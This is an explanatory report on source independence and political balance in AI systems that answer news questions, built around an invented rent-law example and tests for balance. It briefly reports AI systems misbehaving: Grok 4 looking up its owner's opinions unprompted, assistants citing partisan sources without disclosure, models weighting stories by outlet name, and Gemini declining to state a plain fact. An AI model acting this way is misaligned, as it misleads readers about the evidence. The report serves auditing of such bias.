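# Source Independence and Balance in AI Systems That Answer News Questions

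## How an AI system answers a news question, and where slant can enter

A news-answering system is an AI assistant or search engine that answers questions about current events in its own words, usually from articles it has just retrieved. The best-known examples are ChatGPT, Perplexity, Google's Gemini and the AI summaries above Google's search results. With a conventional search engine, the reader gets a ranked list of links and decides which outlet to open, whose figure to believe and how far to credit a dissenting expert. When a news-answering system returns a few paragraphs instead, the software makes those choices, mostly out of the reader's sight.

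Those choices can produce slant, a systematic tilt towards one political side in selection, emphasis or wording. They can also produce errors with no political direction, such as counting five copies of one story as five confirmations.

### How many people get news this way

The Reuters Institute's *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) covers a survey of about 97,500 people in 48 markets. Ten percent of respondents use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 14% in South Korea and 4% in the UK, the lowest of any market surveyed, and it did not grow in the US, the UK, France or Germany. Only 1% of respondents call AI their main source of news, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the same report.

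American use may have grown since. *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey from August 2026 in which 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, and 65% never did. Pew measured use "at least sometimes" and the Reuters Institute measured weekly use, so the two levels are not comparable.

All of these figures cover chatbots that people open on purpose. Many more people come across AI answers while searching. In a separate survey, an average of 57% of respondents across the countries covered had seen one in search results in the past week (Simon, 2026, *AI is becoming an information gateway*). Not all of those answers concerned news. The Reuters Institute notes that Google restricts its AI Overviews for searches about breaking stories and shows them for more contextual questions.

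Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, estimate that between 1.3% and 5% of queries to AI systems seek news. They also cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. If their estimate holds for ChatGPT, people ask it roughly 30 to 125 million news questions daily.

Most people who use chatbots for news usually see only the chatbot's answer. The Reuters Institute found that 42% say they always or often click through to the original story, and people tend to overstate such habits.

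### An invented example: the rent law

Suppose a city passes a law that caps yearly rent increases for sitting tenants, and a resident asks an assistant, "Will the new rent law raise rents?" The system retrieves ten articles from ten outlets:

- Five local papers have reprinted one news agency story. In it, a housing economist forecasts that rents on new leases could rise by 5%, because landlords will set opening rents higher.
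- Two outlets that media-rating organisations place on the left expect little or no rise.
- One outlet rated as right-leaning expects landlords to sell up and rents to climb.
- One site looks like a local paper, but landlords fund it. Its article predicts a jump of 12%.
- One government statistics page gives average rents for recent years and no forecast.

Seven of the ten articles predict a rise. But several articles can share an origin (the reporting, document or statement from which one or more reports take a claim), and these ten have at most six origins. Counted by origin, three of six predict a rise, and one of those three comes from a party with a financial stake in the matter.

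### Turning the question into searches

Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for the question and a language model writes its answer from them. In Google's version, the company's ordinary search ranking picks the pages, so the answer starts out with whatever slant the search engine has.

The system rarely searches for the user's exact words. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. After reviewing the results, it may send narrower queries. A question about the latest drugs aimed at a protein called CCR8 might become "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025". In Google's version, called query fan-out, the model generates several related queries at once, so a question about a weedy lawn also triggers searches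 for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals.

Slant can enter through the wording of a query, before the system fetches any articles. A resident who asks "how much will the rent law push up rents?" assumes that rents will rise, and if the system rewrites the question as "rent cap landlords raise prices", it will find articles that share the assumption. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) measured this effect in ordinary search and found that both the political leaning of the query and the choice of search engine shifted the slant of the sources returned. Right-leaning queries drew more partisan content across engines. The study also raises the possibility that search engines partly counteract a query's slant.

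The sources an AI system uses can also depend on who is asking. When ChatGPT writes its search queries, it can use the user's approximate location and, if the user has turned memory on, saved facts about them. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) put questions about 1,901 news events in nine countries to three search engines and four language models, varying the language of the question and the user's location. For the same events, Google's results overlapped as much as if it had drawn evenly on about 77 outlets when a local asked in the local language, and on 124 when someone in the United States asked in English. The four language models' results varied less with the user, and Perplexity's model did not seem to respond to location at all.

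### Fetching and ranking

An AI system can only retrieve pages it has access to. To appear in Google's AI answers, a page must be in Google's search index and eligible to appear with a text snippet, and its site must not have opted out. Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* recently announced a test of this opt-out, which removes a site from the AI features without affecting its rank in ordinary search. ChatGPT has its own crawler, which each site must allow. Some publishers block such crawlers, and others sell licences to AI companies. According to *ChatGPT’s top news sources revealed*, the British think tank IPPR says these arrangements partly explain why assistants cite different outlets. In the rent example, a right-rated outlet that blocks the crawler is left out of the answer even though nobody excluded it for political reasons.

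The choice of search engine can matter more than any of this. *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression* (2025) compared four engines on queries about LGBTIQ+ people and topics. Sources with no political orientation supplied 80 to 90% of Bing's results and most of Google's, and the rest leaned left more often than right. Mojeek and Yandex, two smaller engines, returned nearly twice as many right-leaning as left-leaning outlets for queries about topics. The same language model would therefore receive quite different sources from Yandex than from Bing.

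Ranking then decides which of the reachable pages come first. OpenAI discloses only that ChatGPT ranks results by "multiple factors" meant to surface relevant, reliable information. Neural retrievers, which match a query to pages by meaning instead of by shared words, are a known source of distortion. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) reviews several experiments in which these retrievers ranked machine-written text above human text with the same meaning. If the landlords' site generates its articles with a language model, it may gain an advantage over the two left-rated outlets, which use human reporters. Duplicates also distort the list. Without a filter for them, the agency story takes five of the ten places instead of one, which keeps out four other articles that might have carried new information.

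### Selecting, writing and citing

The model seldom uses everything it receives, and the outlet's name can affect what it uses. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on pairs of news stories that had the same content but different outlets' names. Several models consistently picked the story under certain names, and instructions to ignore the source had little effect.

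Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the final choice of outlets comes from the model and how much from the search behind it. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) compared which news outlets 12 AI search models cited in conversations with real users. On a scale where 1 means an identical mix of outlets, models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99 against each other, while models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. The similarity within companies seems to come from shared search infrastructure and licences, but a company's models may also share much of their training, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. Kerche and colleagues note more generally that slant can arise in the model's search calls, the search infrastructure, the ranking, the model's selection, or the interaction of these.

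When the model writes its answer, it can introduce slant through emphasis, since a short answer has room for one opening sentence and perhaps two figures. An answer to the rent question that opens with the economist's 5% and mentions the statistics page at the end leaves a different impression from one that opens with the actual rents of recent years, even if both contain the same facts. Summaries also tend to merge conflicting views. Earlier research that Kerche and colleagues review found that language models can reduce several perspectives in their source documents to one, so "economists disagree" may become a single confident forecast.

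AI systems add citations at different stages. In some, the model writes link markers as it generates the answer. In others, separate software matches the finished sentences to documents, so the linked page may support a sentence without being its source. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and measured error rates for assistants are high enough that a separate section covers them.

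Missing attribution can mislead readers as much as a wrong link. "Rents could rise by 5%", followed by a link to a local paper, leaves out that one economist made the forecast and a news agency reported it. If the system links to all five reprints, the claim looks widely confirmed. If it links to the landlords' site under a name that sounds like a newspaper, readers have no reason to suspect that landlords paid for the article.

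The citations in an answer are an incomplete record of what the model received. Kerche and colleagues could list every page retrieved for three of the four language models they studied, but for OpenAI's model they had only the pages cited in its answers.

### What the model already knows

Besides the ten retrieved articles, the model draws on knowledge from its training. A language model learns by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text, and what it learns is stored in its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. Researchers call this parametric knowledge. When the model answers a question, its input contains the question and the retrieved articles, and it computes each new word from that input and its parameters together. Both sources can therefore influence any part of the answer, and the finished text doesn't mark which words came from which source.

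Some of this mixing is necessary because the model has to know what a rent cap is to understand the articles. Background knowledge may also help it recognise that one of the sites belongs to landlords. But its training text also contains decades of argument about rent control, so it may write that most economists expect rent caps to shrink the housing supply, although none of the ten articles contains that claim. The claim could well be true, but the sources don't support it, and a link at the end of the paragraph will make it look as if they do.

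Trained-in knowledge can also be out of date. If the council amended the law after the model's training ended, the model may fill a gap in the articles with a provision from the old draft. Kerche and colleagues tested only events that occurred after the models' training data ended, so that the answers would be more likely to depend on search. Ordinary users do not limit their questions this way. By default, ChatGPT decides whether a question would benefit from a search, and when it does not search, everything in the answer comes from trained-in knowledge.

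The preferences that Khan and colleagues found probably come from the same knowledge. The researchers hypothesize that models learn the reputations of outlets during training, along with facts about the world, and then apply those reputations to any text attributed to an outlet.

### Four properties that come apart

People who complain that an AI system is "biased" about the news may have any of four failures in mind. Each needs different evidence.

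| Property | Definition | Evidence needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | Only reports that do not share an origin count as confirming one another | The articles, traced back to their origins |
| Balance | The cited outlets are spread over political leanings, owners and types in line with a stated baseline | Many answers, and the baseline |
| Even treatment | The same text gets the same weight under any outlet's name, unless the outlets' records of accuracy justify a difference | Repeated runs with the names swapped |
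| Faithfulness | The answer contains only what its sources support, and attributes it correctly | The answer and its sources |

An answer to the rent question might read, "Seven outlets predict that rents will rise, while two expect little change," with links to outlets on the left and the right, a local paper and the statistics page. The links are varied and the count is accurate, but the sources are not independent, because five of the seven outlets predicting a rise are repeating one economist.

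A second answer might get the origins right and accurately report every article it uses, but use only the two left-rated outlets and the statistics page. One such answer proves little about balance, but several hundred would be a pattern if outlets on the right had also published relevant reporting on those questions.

A system could draw on all six origins, give the agency story the weight of a single origin, and still write that rents "will" rise by 5% when the economist had said "could". That answer would fail only on faithfulness, and a reader who checked the range of links would find nothing wrong.

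Uneven treatment is the hardest of the four to notice, because no single answer shows it. To detect it, someone has to put a left-rated outlet's name on the right-rated outlet's article, change nothing else, and run the question again, preferably many times because answers vary between runs. If the prediction then consistently moves from the last sentence of the answer to the first, the outlet's name is causing the change.

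"Independence" also has a second sense. Editorial independence is an outlet's freedom from control or funding by a party, government or interest that it reports on. The landlords' site lacks it, although the site may have done its own research, which would make its article an independent report in the table's sense. This matters for correcting slant as well as for detecting it. A developer who notices that the answer uses two left-rated outlets and only one right-rated one might tell the system to add another source that predicts a rise. Apart from the agency story, the only other source predicting a rise among the ten is the site that the landlords pay for.

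## What a rule of balance can require

Telling a system to "be balanced" leaves open how it should treat the landlords' article. The instruction could mean giving forecasts of a rise and forecasts of no rise the same number of sentences, giving each forecast room in proportion to its support, saying nothing about the merits of the law, or reporting the facts even when they help only one side. People use the word in all four senses, and an answer can satisfy one by violating another. A developer therefore has to choose among them and write the choice into a specification, a statement of how the system should behave that is precise enough to train and test against.

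### Four requirements, written as tests

Equal space is the simplest rule to write down. Each side gets the same number of words, within 10%, and a short script can check this. But the script can't determine what the sides are. The rent question has two sides if they are predictions ("rents will rise" and "rents won't"), and at least four if they are the groups involved (tenants, landlords, the council and people still looking for a flat).

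Due weight means covering each view in proportion to its support in reliable sources. To test an answer for due weight, judges who have not seen it rank the competing views by their support in an agreed list of sources. The answer passes if it gives no view more space than a higher-ranked view.

The two main models for due weight predate AI assistants. The BBC's Editorial Guidelines set a standard of "due" impartiality, meaning adequate and appropriate to the subject, the type of programme and what the audience expects. Under the guidelines, this usually takes more than setting one opinion against its opposite. Under Wikipedia's policy on a neutral point of view, editors should represent all significant views that reliable sources have published, in proportion to their prominence in those sources. An article on the general subject may omit the views of very small minorities.

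Other people use "balance" to mean that the system should offer no opinion of its own. To test this, a checker deletes every statement that the answer attributes to a named person or organisation. The rest must not praise or blame a side or recommend a policy. An unattributed statement that "the cap brings overdue relief" fails because "overdue" expresses approval of the cap.

The last requirement is that an answer say plainly whether a factual claim is true when the evidence settles it, even if that favours one side. A fair test needs settled claims, about half unwelcome to the left and half to the right, and must require equally plain answers on both halves. Otherwise a system could pass while stating one side's errors more plainly than the other's.

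### Where the requirements conflict

Suppose someone asks a settled question that a vocal minority still disputes, such as whether human activity is warming the climate. A rule of equal space would give half the answer to the people who deny it. This would be false balance, which means presenting two positions as equally supported when the evidence strongly favours one. A rule of due weight would give the deniers a sentence or nothing, and accuracy requires a plain yes. In 2018 BBC managers told staff that impartial coverage did not need to include a climate change denier, just as a report of a finished football match does not need someone to dispute the score.

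Due weight is difficult to apply here because it depends on whose support counts. Climate change denial is much more common among voters than among climate scientists, so an answer weighted by public opinion gives it far more space than one weighted by research. Wikipedia's policy explicitly measures prevalence in reliable sources, not among the public. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public statement of how its models should behave, asks for attention in proportion to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". It does not specify whose acceptance counts, or what to do when acceptance and evidence conflict.

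A ban on opinions can also keep a system from stating facts. In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had harmed society more, and Gemini replied that it was up to each person to decide. *AI's Political Architecture* presents this reply as the result of a developer pursuing neutrality at all costs. The essay also calls it "enormously difficult" to decide which questions the evidence has settled. That seems right, and it means that applying the accuracy requirement involves an unstated judgement about what is settled. A developer can at least apply the same threshold to claims that help either side.

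Whether the city *should* have capped rents is a dispute about values, unlike whether rents will rise. The facts people argue from must still be accurate, but rent data can't settle how much a sitting tenant's security is worth compared with a newcomer's chance of finding a flat. Due weight also works badly here. If 70% of newspaper editorials oppose the cap, giving the opposition 70% of the answer reproduces the slant of editorial writers. The ban on opinions matters most in this case, and equal space is a reasonable fallback because there is no better way to divide the answer.

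Even on questions of value, few people want an absolute ban on taking a stance. OpenAI asks its models to take no stance on moral questions such as euthanasia, but to state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

Rules of balance can fail when an event is moving fast and only one side has published anything. Suppose there is a fire at a chemical plant. Within the hour the operator announces that no toxic smoke has escaped, while the fire service and the residents' association have published nothing. The system cannot give all three equal space without inventing what the other two think. If it applies due weight to what has been published, the whole answer will consist of the operator's account. The ban on opinions doesn't prevent this, because a system can comply by repeating the press release and attributing it to the company.

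Accuracy is the most useful guide in this case, provided that it includes conveying how certain a claim is. The answer should attribute the claim to the operator, say when the operator made it, and add that no other party has yet confirmed it. It should not infer anything from the lack of confirmation. Perplexity made a similar mistake in a BBC-led test. When asked whether Musk had made a Nazi salute, it found nothing on the matter in one Georgian broadcaster's articles and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

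These cases suggest an order of priority. Accuracy comes first on questions of fact, and the ban on opinions applies to questions that facts cannot settle. When views differ in support, each then gets space according to its due weight. Views get equal space only when nobody can rank them.

A specification also has to prevent an AI system from avoiding controversial issues by refusing to answer. From 1949 to 1987, the US Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Critics complained that many stations avoided such issues instead, for fear of having to give airtime to everyone.

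### What companies and governments ask for

OpenAI's document includes three of the four requirements, omitting equal space, and sorts them by type of question. On factual questions, the model should emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should give context and perspectives without taking a stance. When a topic has several perspectives, the model should describe the significant ones fairly, "particularly those supported by reliable sources", and give the strongest arguments for each. Where no valid opposing view exists, it should avoid "false neutrality". The document also treats refusing to discuss a polarising topic as pursuing an agenda.

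A rule of balance depends heavily on separating questions of fact from questions of judgement, but news questions often combine the two. Answering "Is the rent law working?" requires establishing a fact and judging what the law is for.

OpenAI later revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, these revisions dealt mainly with other matters, and the notes list no change to these rules on objectivity. The August revision clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises, which is relevant to questions like "how much will the law push up rents?"

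These rules are defaults. OpenAI argued in the first version of its *Model Spec* (2024) that fixed rules "simply aren't the right tool" for conflicts such as how to approach controversial topics. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction from a user or developer can override objectivity. The company also restates its pledge never to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity. Another company can therefore instruct a news app built on the same model to argue one side without breaching the *Model Spec*. An audit of that app shows little about whether ChatGPT meets OpenAI's standard, and an audit of ChatGPT shows little about the app.

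Anthropic lists six ideal behaviours for its Claude models in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Claude should:

- avoid unsolicited political opinions and lean towards balanced information;
- stay accurate and comprehensive on any topic;
- make the best case for most viewpoints when asked, in terms their supporters would recognise;
- represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking;
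- prefer neutral terms to loaded ones;
- engage respectfully with a range of views, without unsolicited judgement or persuasion.

The condition in the fourth item prevents the duty to show several perspectives from turning into false balance on settled questions. In January 2026, Anthropic published a longer document, *Claude's constitution*, which keeps the same broad defaults on politics. Askell was its main author, and Carlsmith wrote large parts of it.

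*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), White House memorandum M-26-04, orders US federal agencies to write two principles into new contracts for language models. The first, "truth-seeking", requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires it to be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas", a phrase the memorandum does not define. Developers must also not *intentionally* encode partisan judgements, unless the user prompts them or can readily see them. It is unclear whether that wording covers an unintended slant from a search engine's ranking. The memorandum binds agencies and their suppliers, exempts national security systems and expires after two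 years unless the government extends it.

### Which texts cover the choice of sources

Most of these texts cover what a model writes, with little on which articles it should use as sources. M-26-04 mentions sources only in saying that an agency may ask a vendor whether its product has a feature that makes the model cite them. None of Anthropic's six behaviours concerns how sources are selected. Under the constitution, Claude should be sceptical of content from unreliable websites, but that rule concerns trust rather than balance. OpenAI prefers "reliable sources" without defining them.

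OpenAI has a rule against uneven treatment of people. In its example, a model grades the same proof of Pythagoras's theorem twice, once under the name Mike and once under Maria, and must give both the same mark. The rule could easily be extended to the names of news outlets, but OpenAI's example doesn't cover them.

xAI, the maker of Grok, has given more direct instructions about sources and has changed them often. In spring 2025 it told Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media. By early July, as Fortune (2025) reported, Grok was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased". For Grok 4, The Decoder found a similar warning alongside a request that on contentious topics the model seek a "distribution of sources representing all parties and stakeholders". On July 11 xAI told Grok to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media",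 and four days later it went back to an earlier prompt, according to a second article in The Decoder. Anyone who audits Grok against its maker's instructions has to record the date.

These instructions conflict. Seeking sources from all parties is a rule of citation balance, and following it on the rent question would mean deliberately including the landlords' site. The warning about the media conflicts with even treatment because it lowers the weight of a whole class of outlets, whatever their records of accuracy. Published wording is also a poor guide to behaviour. Grok 4's logs showed it searching for Musk's opinions on immigration and abortion, although it had not been instructed to. xAI has since said that the model no longer does this.

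The most detailed treatment of sources comes from public broadcasters. *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist, 2025) draws on more than 3,000 answers that 22 broadcasters evaluated for the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU). It lists four components of a good answer: accuracy, context, a clear line between opinion and fact, and sourcing. It also sorts what went wrong in the answers into 38 "failure modes". Of these, 14 concern sourcing and four bear directly on balance.

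- *Omitted viewpoints.* The answer leaves out an important view, or fails to show how strong opposing views are. Copilot drew on an article about a radio debate and gave only one of the two positions. The definition also covers false balance and false consensus, so adding the missing side does not always cure the fault.
- *Partisan sources.* The answer supports a factual claim with a source tied to one of the parties and does not disclose the tie. Asked how long Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy. The evaluator objected that the answer lacked the context of two constitutional changes that had favoured him.
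- *Weak editorial control.* The answer relies on a publisher with a record of unreliable or unverifiable content. ChatGPT cited a Reddit thread to explain why eastern Germans vote for the AfD, a right-wing party, and Gemini cited a chat with Gemini. The Toolkit's authors call this "inherently a question of judgement".
- *Misattributed agency copy.* Perplexity wrote "According to RTBF" about articles that the Belgian broadcaster had taken almost entirely from news agencies.

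The rule on partisan sources works well for the rent example because it lets a system use the landlords' article as long as the reader learns who paid for it. A ban would exclude a forecast that may contain real data, and xAI's "all parties and stakeholders" wording would allow the article without a label.

The taxonomy still has gaps. Its rule on agency copy protects the agency's credit, but a system could follow it perfectly ("according to a news agency, in five local papers") and still count the five papers as five confirmations. Evaluators also mark one answer at a time, so they cannot detect poor citation balance or uneven treatment. The authors work for organisations whose articles the assistants use, and they openly state an interest in protecting those organisations' brands. The failures are still real, but this may help explain why attribution gets so much attention.

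### Whether neutrality is possible at all

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, hold that no system can be completely free of political bias. Their case can be laid out in steps:

1. A neutral system favours no political view over another.
2. Whether an answer favours a view depends on where the observer puts the middle, and observers disagree. An answer about public health insurance that looks centrist in Sweden may look left-wing in Texas.
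3. Even if everyone agreed on the middle, people choose the training text, design the training and phrase the questions. Each step brings in leanings that nobody can remove entirely.
4. Declining to answer is no way out, because silence has political effects too.
5. So no system is fully neutral.

They add that full neutrality would not always be desirable. A system would be worse if it stayed neutral between a true claim and a false one.

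The conclusion follows if neutrality is all or nothing, and the premises have support outside the paper. Anthropic acknowledges that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". *AI's Political Architecture* starts from the position that contested political issues have no ground truth. OpenAI takes the fourth step when it argues that refusing a topic endorses the status quo.

Fisher and colleagues also give the main reply. Drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, they argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so imperfect neutrality can still be useful. They propose ways to approximate it, such as presenting a range of reasonable views, being open about a system's leanings, and having many systems with different leanings.

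But to call one system *more* neutral than another, as the reply does, someone has to measure how far each is from the middle, and the second premise was that people disagree about where the middle is. One of two partial ways around this is to test for consistency. Swapping outlets' names, for example, exposes uneven treatment even if people disagree about the middle. OpenAI and Anthropic use a similar idea in their bias tests, which compare answers to questions worded from opposite sides.

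Another step is to find out how much observers disagree. In the survey described in *AI's Political Architecture*, Republicans saw more left-wing slant in AI answers than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw it in three of the five models shown. That is a fair amount of agreement, at least among Americans and on the questions chosen.

Neither consistency tests nor due weight covers everything. A system can pass a consistency test by treating two sides identically while never mentioning a third. Due weight always needs a baseline, because somebody has to choose which sources count as reliable. The impossibility argument therefore does limit what a specification can guarantee. A clause reading "the answer shall be neutral" can't be tested unless it names its baseline. Naming the baseline also lets people who dislike it argue about it openly. M-26-04 is enforceable to the extent that agencies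 read its neutrality principle as requiring balance relative to a stated baseline.

### A specification for the rent question

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents test scenarios for the clauses of OpenAI's Model Spec. The specification below also pairs clauses with tests, using the question "Will the new rent law raise rents?" and the ten articles described earlier. Each test needs many runs, and "the same" means the same on average across those runs.

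| Clause | Observable test |
|---|---|
| Attribute each forecast to whoever made it, and keep its degree of certainty. | Every forecast names its source, and "could" never becomes "will". |
| Say whose rents a forecast concerns. | The 5% figure appears only with a mention of new leases. |
| Treat reprints as one forecast. | Remove four of the five reprints. The economist's forecast keeps the same room, and any count of forecasts stays the same. |
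| Give forecasts room according to the evidence behind them. | Judges who have not seen the answer rank the forecasts by the data and reasoning offered. No forecast gets more words than one ranked above it. |
| Give the same article the same weight under any outlet's name, unless records of accuracy justify a difference. | Swap the names of a left-rated and a right-rated outlet with similar records. The order, length and hedging of the two forecasts stay the same. |
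| Disclose a source's stake in the matter. | Any sentence that uses the landlords' site mentions who funds it. |
| Report a gap as a gap. | Remove both left-rated articles. The answer does not claim that forecasters agree. |
| Answer, but give no verdict on the law. | The system does not refuse. With attributed statements deleted, nothing praises, blames or recommends. |
| Do not adopt the question's premise. | "How much will the law push up rents?" produces the same forecasts in the same order. |

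An answer that passes might begin: "Forecasts differ. The law caps yearly increases for sitting tenants, so your rent will depend largely on whether you stay or move. One housing economist told a news agency that rents on new leases could rise by 5%, because landlords will set opening rents higher." It would then name the two outlets that expect little or no rise and the one that expects landlords to sell their properties. If it used the 12% forecast, it would add that landlords fund the site. It would present the government's figures as a record of past rents.

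The clause about whose rents a forecast covers has little to do with politics, but it may help the reader more than any of the others. If the outlets that expect little change are writing about sitting tenants and the economist is writing about new ones, they may disagree less than they appear to. A system that only gave both sides equal space would present this difference in subject as a disagreement.

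Under the table, the landlords' forecast loses no weight because of its funding. If the site publishes a sound method and the right-rated outlet offers only a hunch, the site's forecast should get more space, with the label attached. Some readers will find that too generous to a source with money at stake. A developer who agrees can add a clause that such a source must never be the only support for a claim, and test it by removing every other article that predicts a rise.

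Ranking forecasts by evidence is the hardest test to run, because it needs people who can judge a housing forecast, and they may disagree. A developer might instead give the job to the model that writes the answers. If that model treats the number of articles as evidence, a judge built on it may well do the same and pass an answer that counts the economist five times. *SpecEval* (2025) examines a related problem by checking whether a company's written specification, its model's answers, and the judgments of its own model acting as judge agree.

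## When several reports count as one source

The specification for the rent question includes the clause "treat reprints as one forecast". That clause is easy to test once somebody has marked which of the ten articles are reprints. But a system in use gets the articles unmarked, so it has to work out which ones share an origin and how much weight to give the extra ones.

### Four meanings of "several sources"

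*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) distinguishes four things that someone may mean by saying that several sources confirm a claim. Textual similarity is how much wording two articles share. Dependence of information means that one report took its information from the other, or that both took it from a common origin. Independence of reporting means that the outlets gathered their information separately. Corroboration concerns whether the claim is true, which is what the reader wants to know.

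Software can measure how similar two articles are, but it can only estimate from that similarity whether they share a source. The estimate can be too high or too low. Two newspapers with the same login page or closing disclaimer look alike even if neither copied any news. A reporter who rewrites an agency story about a rent law in different words produces an article that looks independent but adds no information.

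Sources can also lack independence without copying each other. Two outlets might agree in advance to publish the same false claim, each in its own words, without either one investigating it. Metales and colleagues call this collusion. Even independent reports can all be wrong, and a single report can be right.

A shared origin matters only for some claims. If the resident asks what the rent law says, the text of the law is enough to answer the question. But if the resident asks what the law will do, agreement between forecasts is better evidence when they were made independently.

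### How much a copy adds

Take a claim that has a probability of 0.2 before anyone reports it. An outlet that investigates for itself would report the claim with probability 0.6 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio between those two numbers, 3, is the likelihood ratio of a report. Under Bayes' rule, each independent report multiplies the odds of the claim by this ratio. (Odds are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.)

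One report raises the odds to 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, a probability of 0.75/1.75, or about 0.43. Three independent reports raise them to 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, a probability of about 0.87.

If the second and third outlets reprint whatever the first one publishes, then once the first report is out, the second is certain to appear whether the claim is true or false. Its likelihood ratio is 1/1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The same is true of the third, so all three reports together give 0.43, the same as one report, and more copies would not change that.

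Most outlets fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose each later outlet copies the first with probability 0.8 and otherwise investigates for itself. If the claim is true, a later outlet repeats it with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. If it is false, the probability is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.84. The ratio is 0.92/0.84, about 1.10, so two such outlets after the first raise the probability that the claim is true to about 0.47. About twelve such outlets would add as much evidence as one independent report.

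An outlet that usually copies can disagree with the first report only when it has checked the claim itself. The chance that it disagrees is 0.2 × 0.4 if the claim is true and 0.2 × 0.8 if it is false. The 0.2 chance that it checked cancels out, so the ratio is 0.5, the same as for an outlet that never copies. A system that discounts an outlet's agreement because it often copies should therefore still give its disagreement full weight.

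The calculation assumes that outlets copy true and false stories equally often, but editors may copy true ones more often. If they reprint 80% of true stories and 70% of false ones, a repeated claim has a ratio of about 1.21, still well below 3. The calculation also assumes that independent outlets do not share a cause of error. If two economists build separate forecasts on the same faulty rent statistics, multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence even though neither copied anyone.

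### Ten articles, six origins

The ten articles in the rent example have at most six origins, because five of them reprint the same agency story. If both left-rated outlets took their view from the same tenants' union study, the maximum would fall to five, and comparing their wording might not reveal the shared source.

The number of independent sources also depends on the claim. The 5% figure for new leases has one origin. The broader claim that rents will rise has three, and the claim that they will hardly move has two. The statistics page supports neither forecast.

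As in the previous calculation, the probability that rents will rise starts at 0.2, each prediction of a rise triples the odds, and each prediction of little or no change halves them. A system that treats all nine forecasts as independent arrives at a probability of 0.99, while one that counts only the five origins, three predicting a rise and two predicting little or no change, arrives at 0.63.

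The 0.63 figure still depends on treating the landlords' site as an ordinary forecaster. A site funded by landlords would probably predict a rise whether or not one was coming, so its ratio should be close to 1. Setting it to 1 lowers the probability to 0.36. The inputs are invented and these results are not forecasts, but two decisions about which sources to count have changed the answer from near certainty to "probably not".

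### Finding copies by their wording

The usual way to find reprints is near-duplicate hashing. Metales and colleagues applied it to a large collection of news in these steps:

1. Take the first 2,000 characters of each article, roughly 330 words.
2. List every run of five consecutive words. These runs are called shingles, and they overlap, so 330 words give 326 of them.
3. Define the similarity of two articles as the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together. This is the Jaccard similarity. It runs from 0 to 1.
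4. Compress each article into 64 numbers. A hash function turns every shingle into an arbitrary number, and the software keeps the smallest. Two articles have the same smallest number with a probability equal to their Jaccard similarity, so after 64 different hash functions, the share of matching numbers estimates it. This technique is called MinHash.
5. Sort the articles so that those with matching stretches of numbers fall into the same bucket, and compare only articles that share a bucket. This is locality-sensitive hashing. Without it, 200,000 articles would require about 20 billion comparisons.
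6. Link pairs from different outlets with an estimated similarity of at least 0.6, and join linked pairs into groups, called chains.

The method still works after light editing. Changing one word in a 330-word text alters at most five shingles and leaves the similarity at about 0.97. Metales and colleagues edited 200 articles the way client papers edit agency copy, removing the dateline, the credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. The detector still linked 92% of them to their originals.

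Even light rewording can defeat the detector. The phrase "rents on new leases could rise by five percent" has five shingles, or runs of five consecutive words, and all of them contain "could". Replacing "could" with "may" therefore reduces the similarity between the two phrases to zero. A writer who changes every fifth word can keep an article's entire content and share no shingles with it. When three language models rewrote the same 200 articles, the detector linked none of the rewrites to the originals.

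Chains can also join two articles that do not resemble each other if both resemble a third. Among chains of three or more articles, only 5% contained a pair below the similarity threshold of 0.6, and 98% of the articles were direct near-copies of the earliest one in their chain.

### Finding copies by their mistakes

Accurate sources agree with each other, so agreement alone does not prove copying. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, point out that two careful booksellers will list the same authors for the same book without any contact. They suggest looking for shared mistakes, as teachers do with multiple-choice tests, because two pupils who give the same wrong answers have probably copied.

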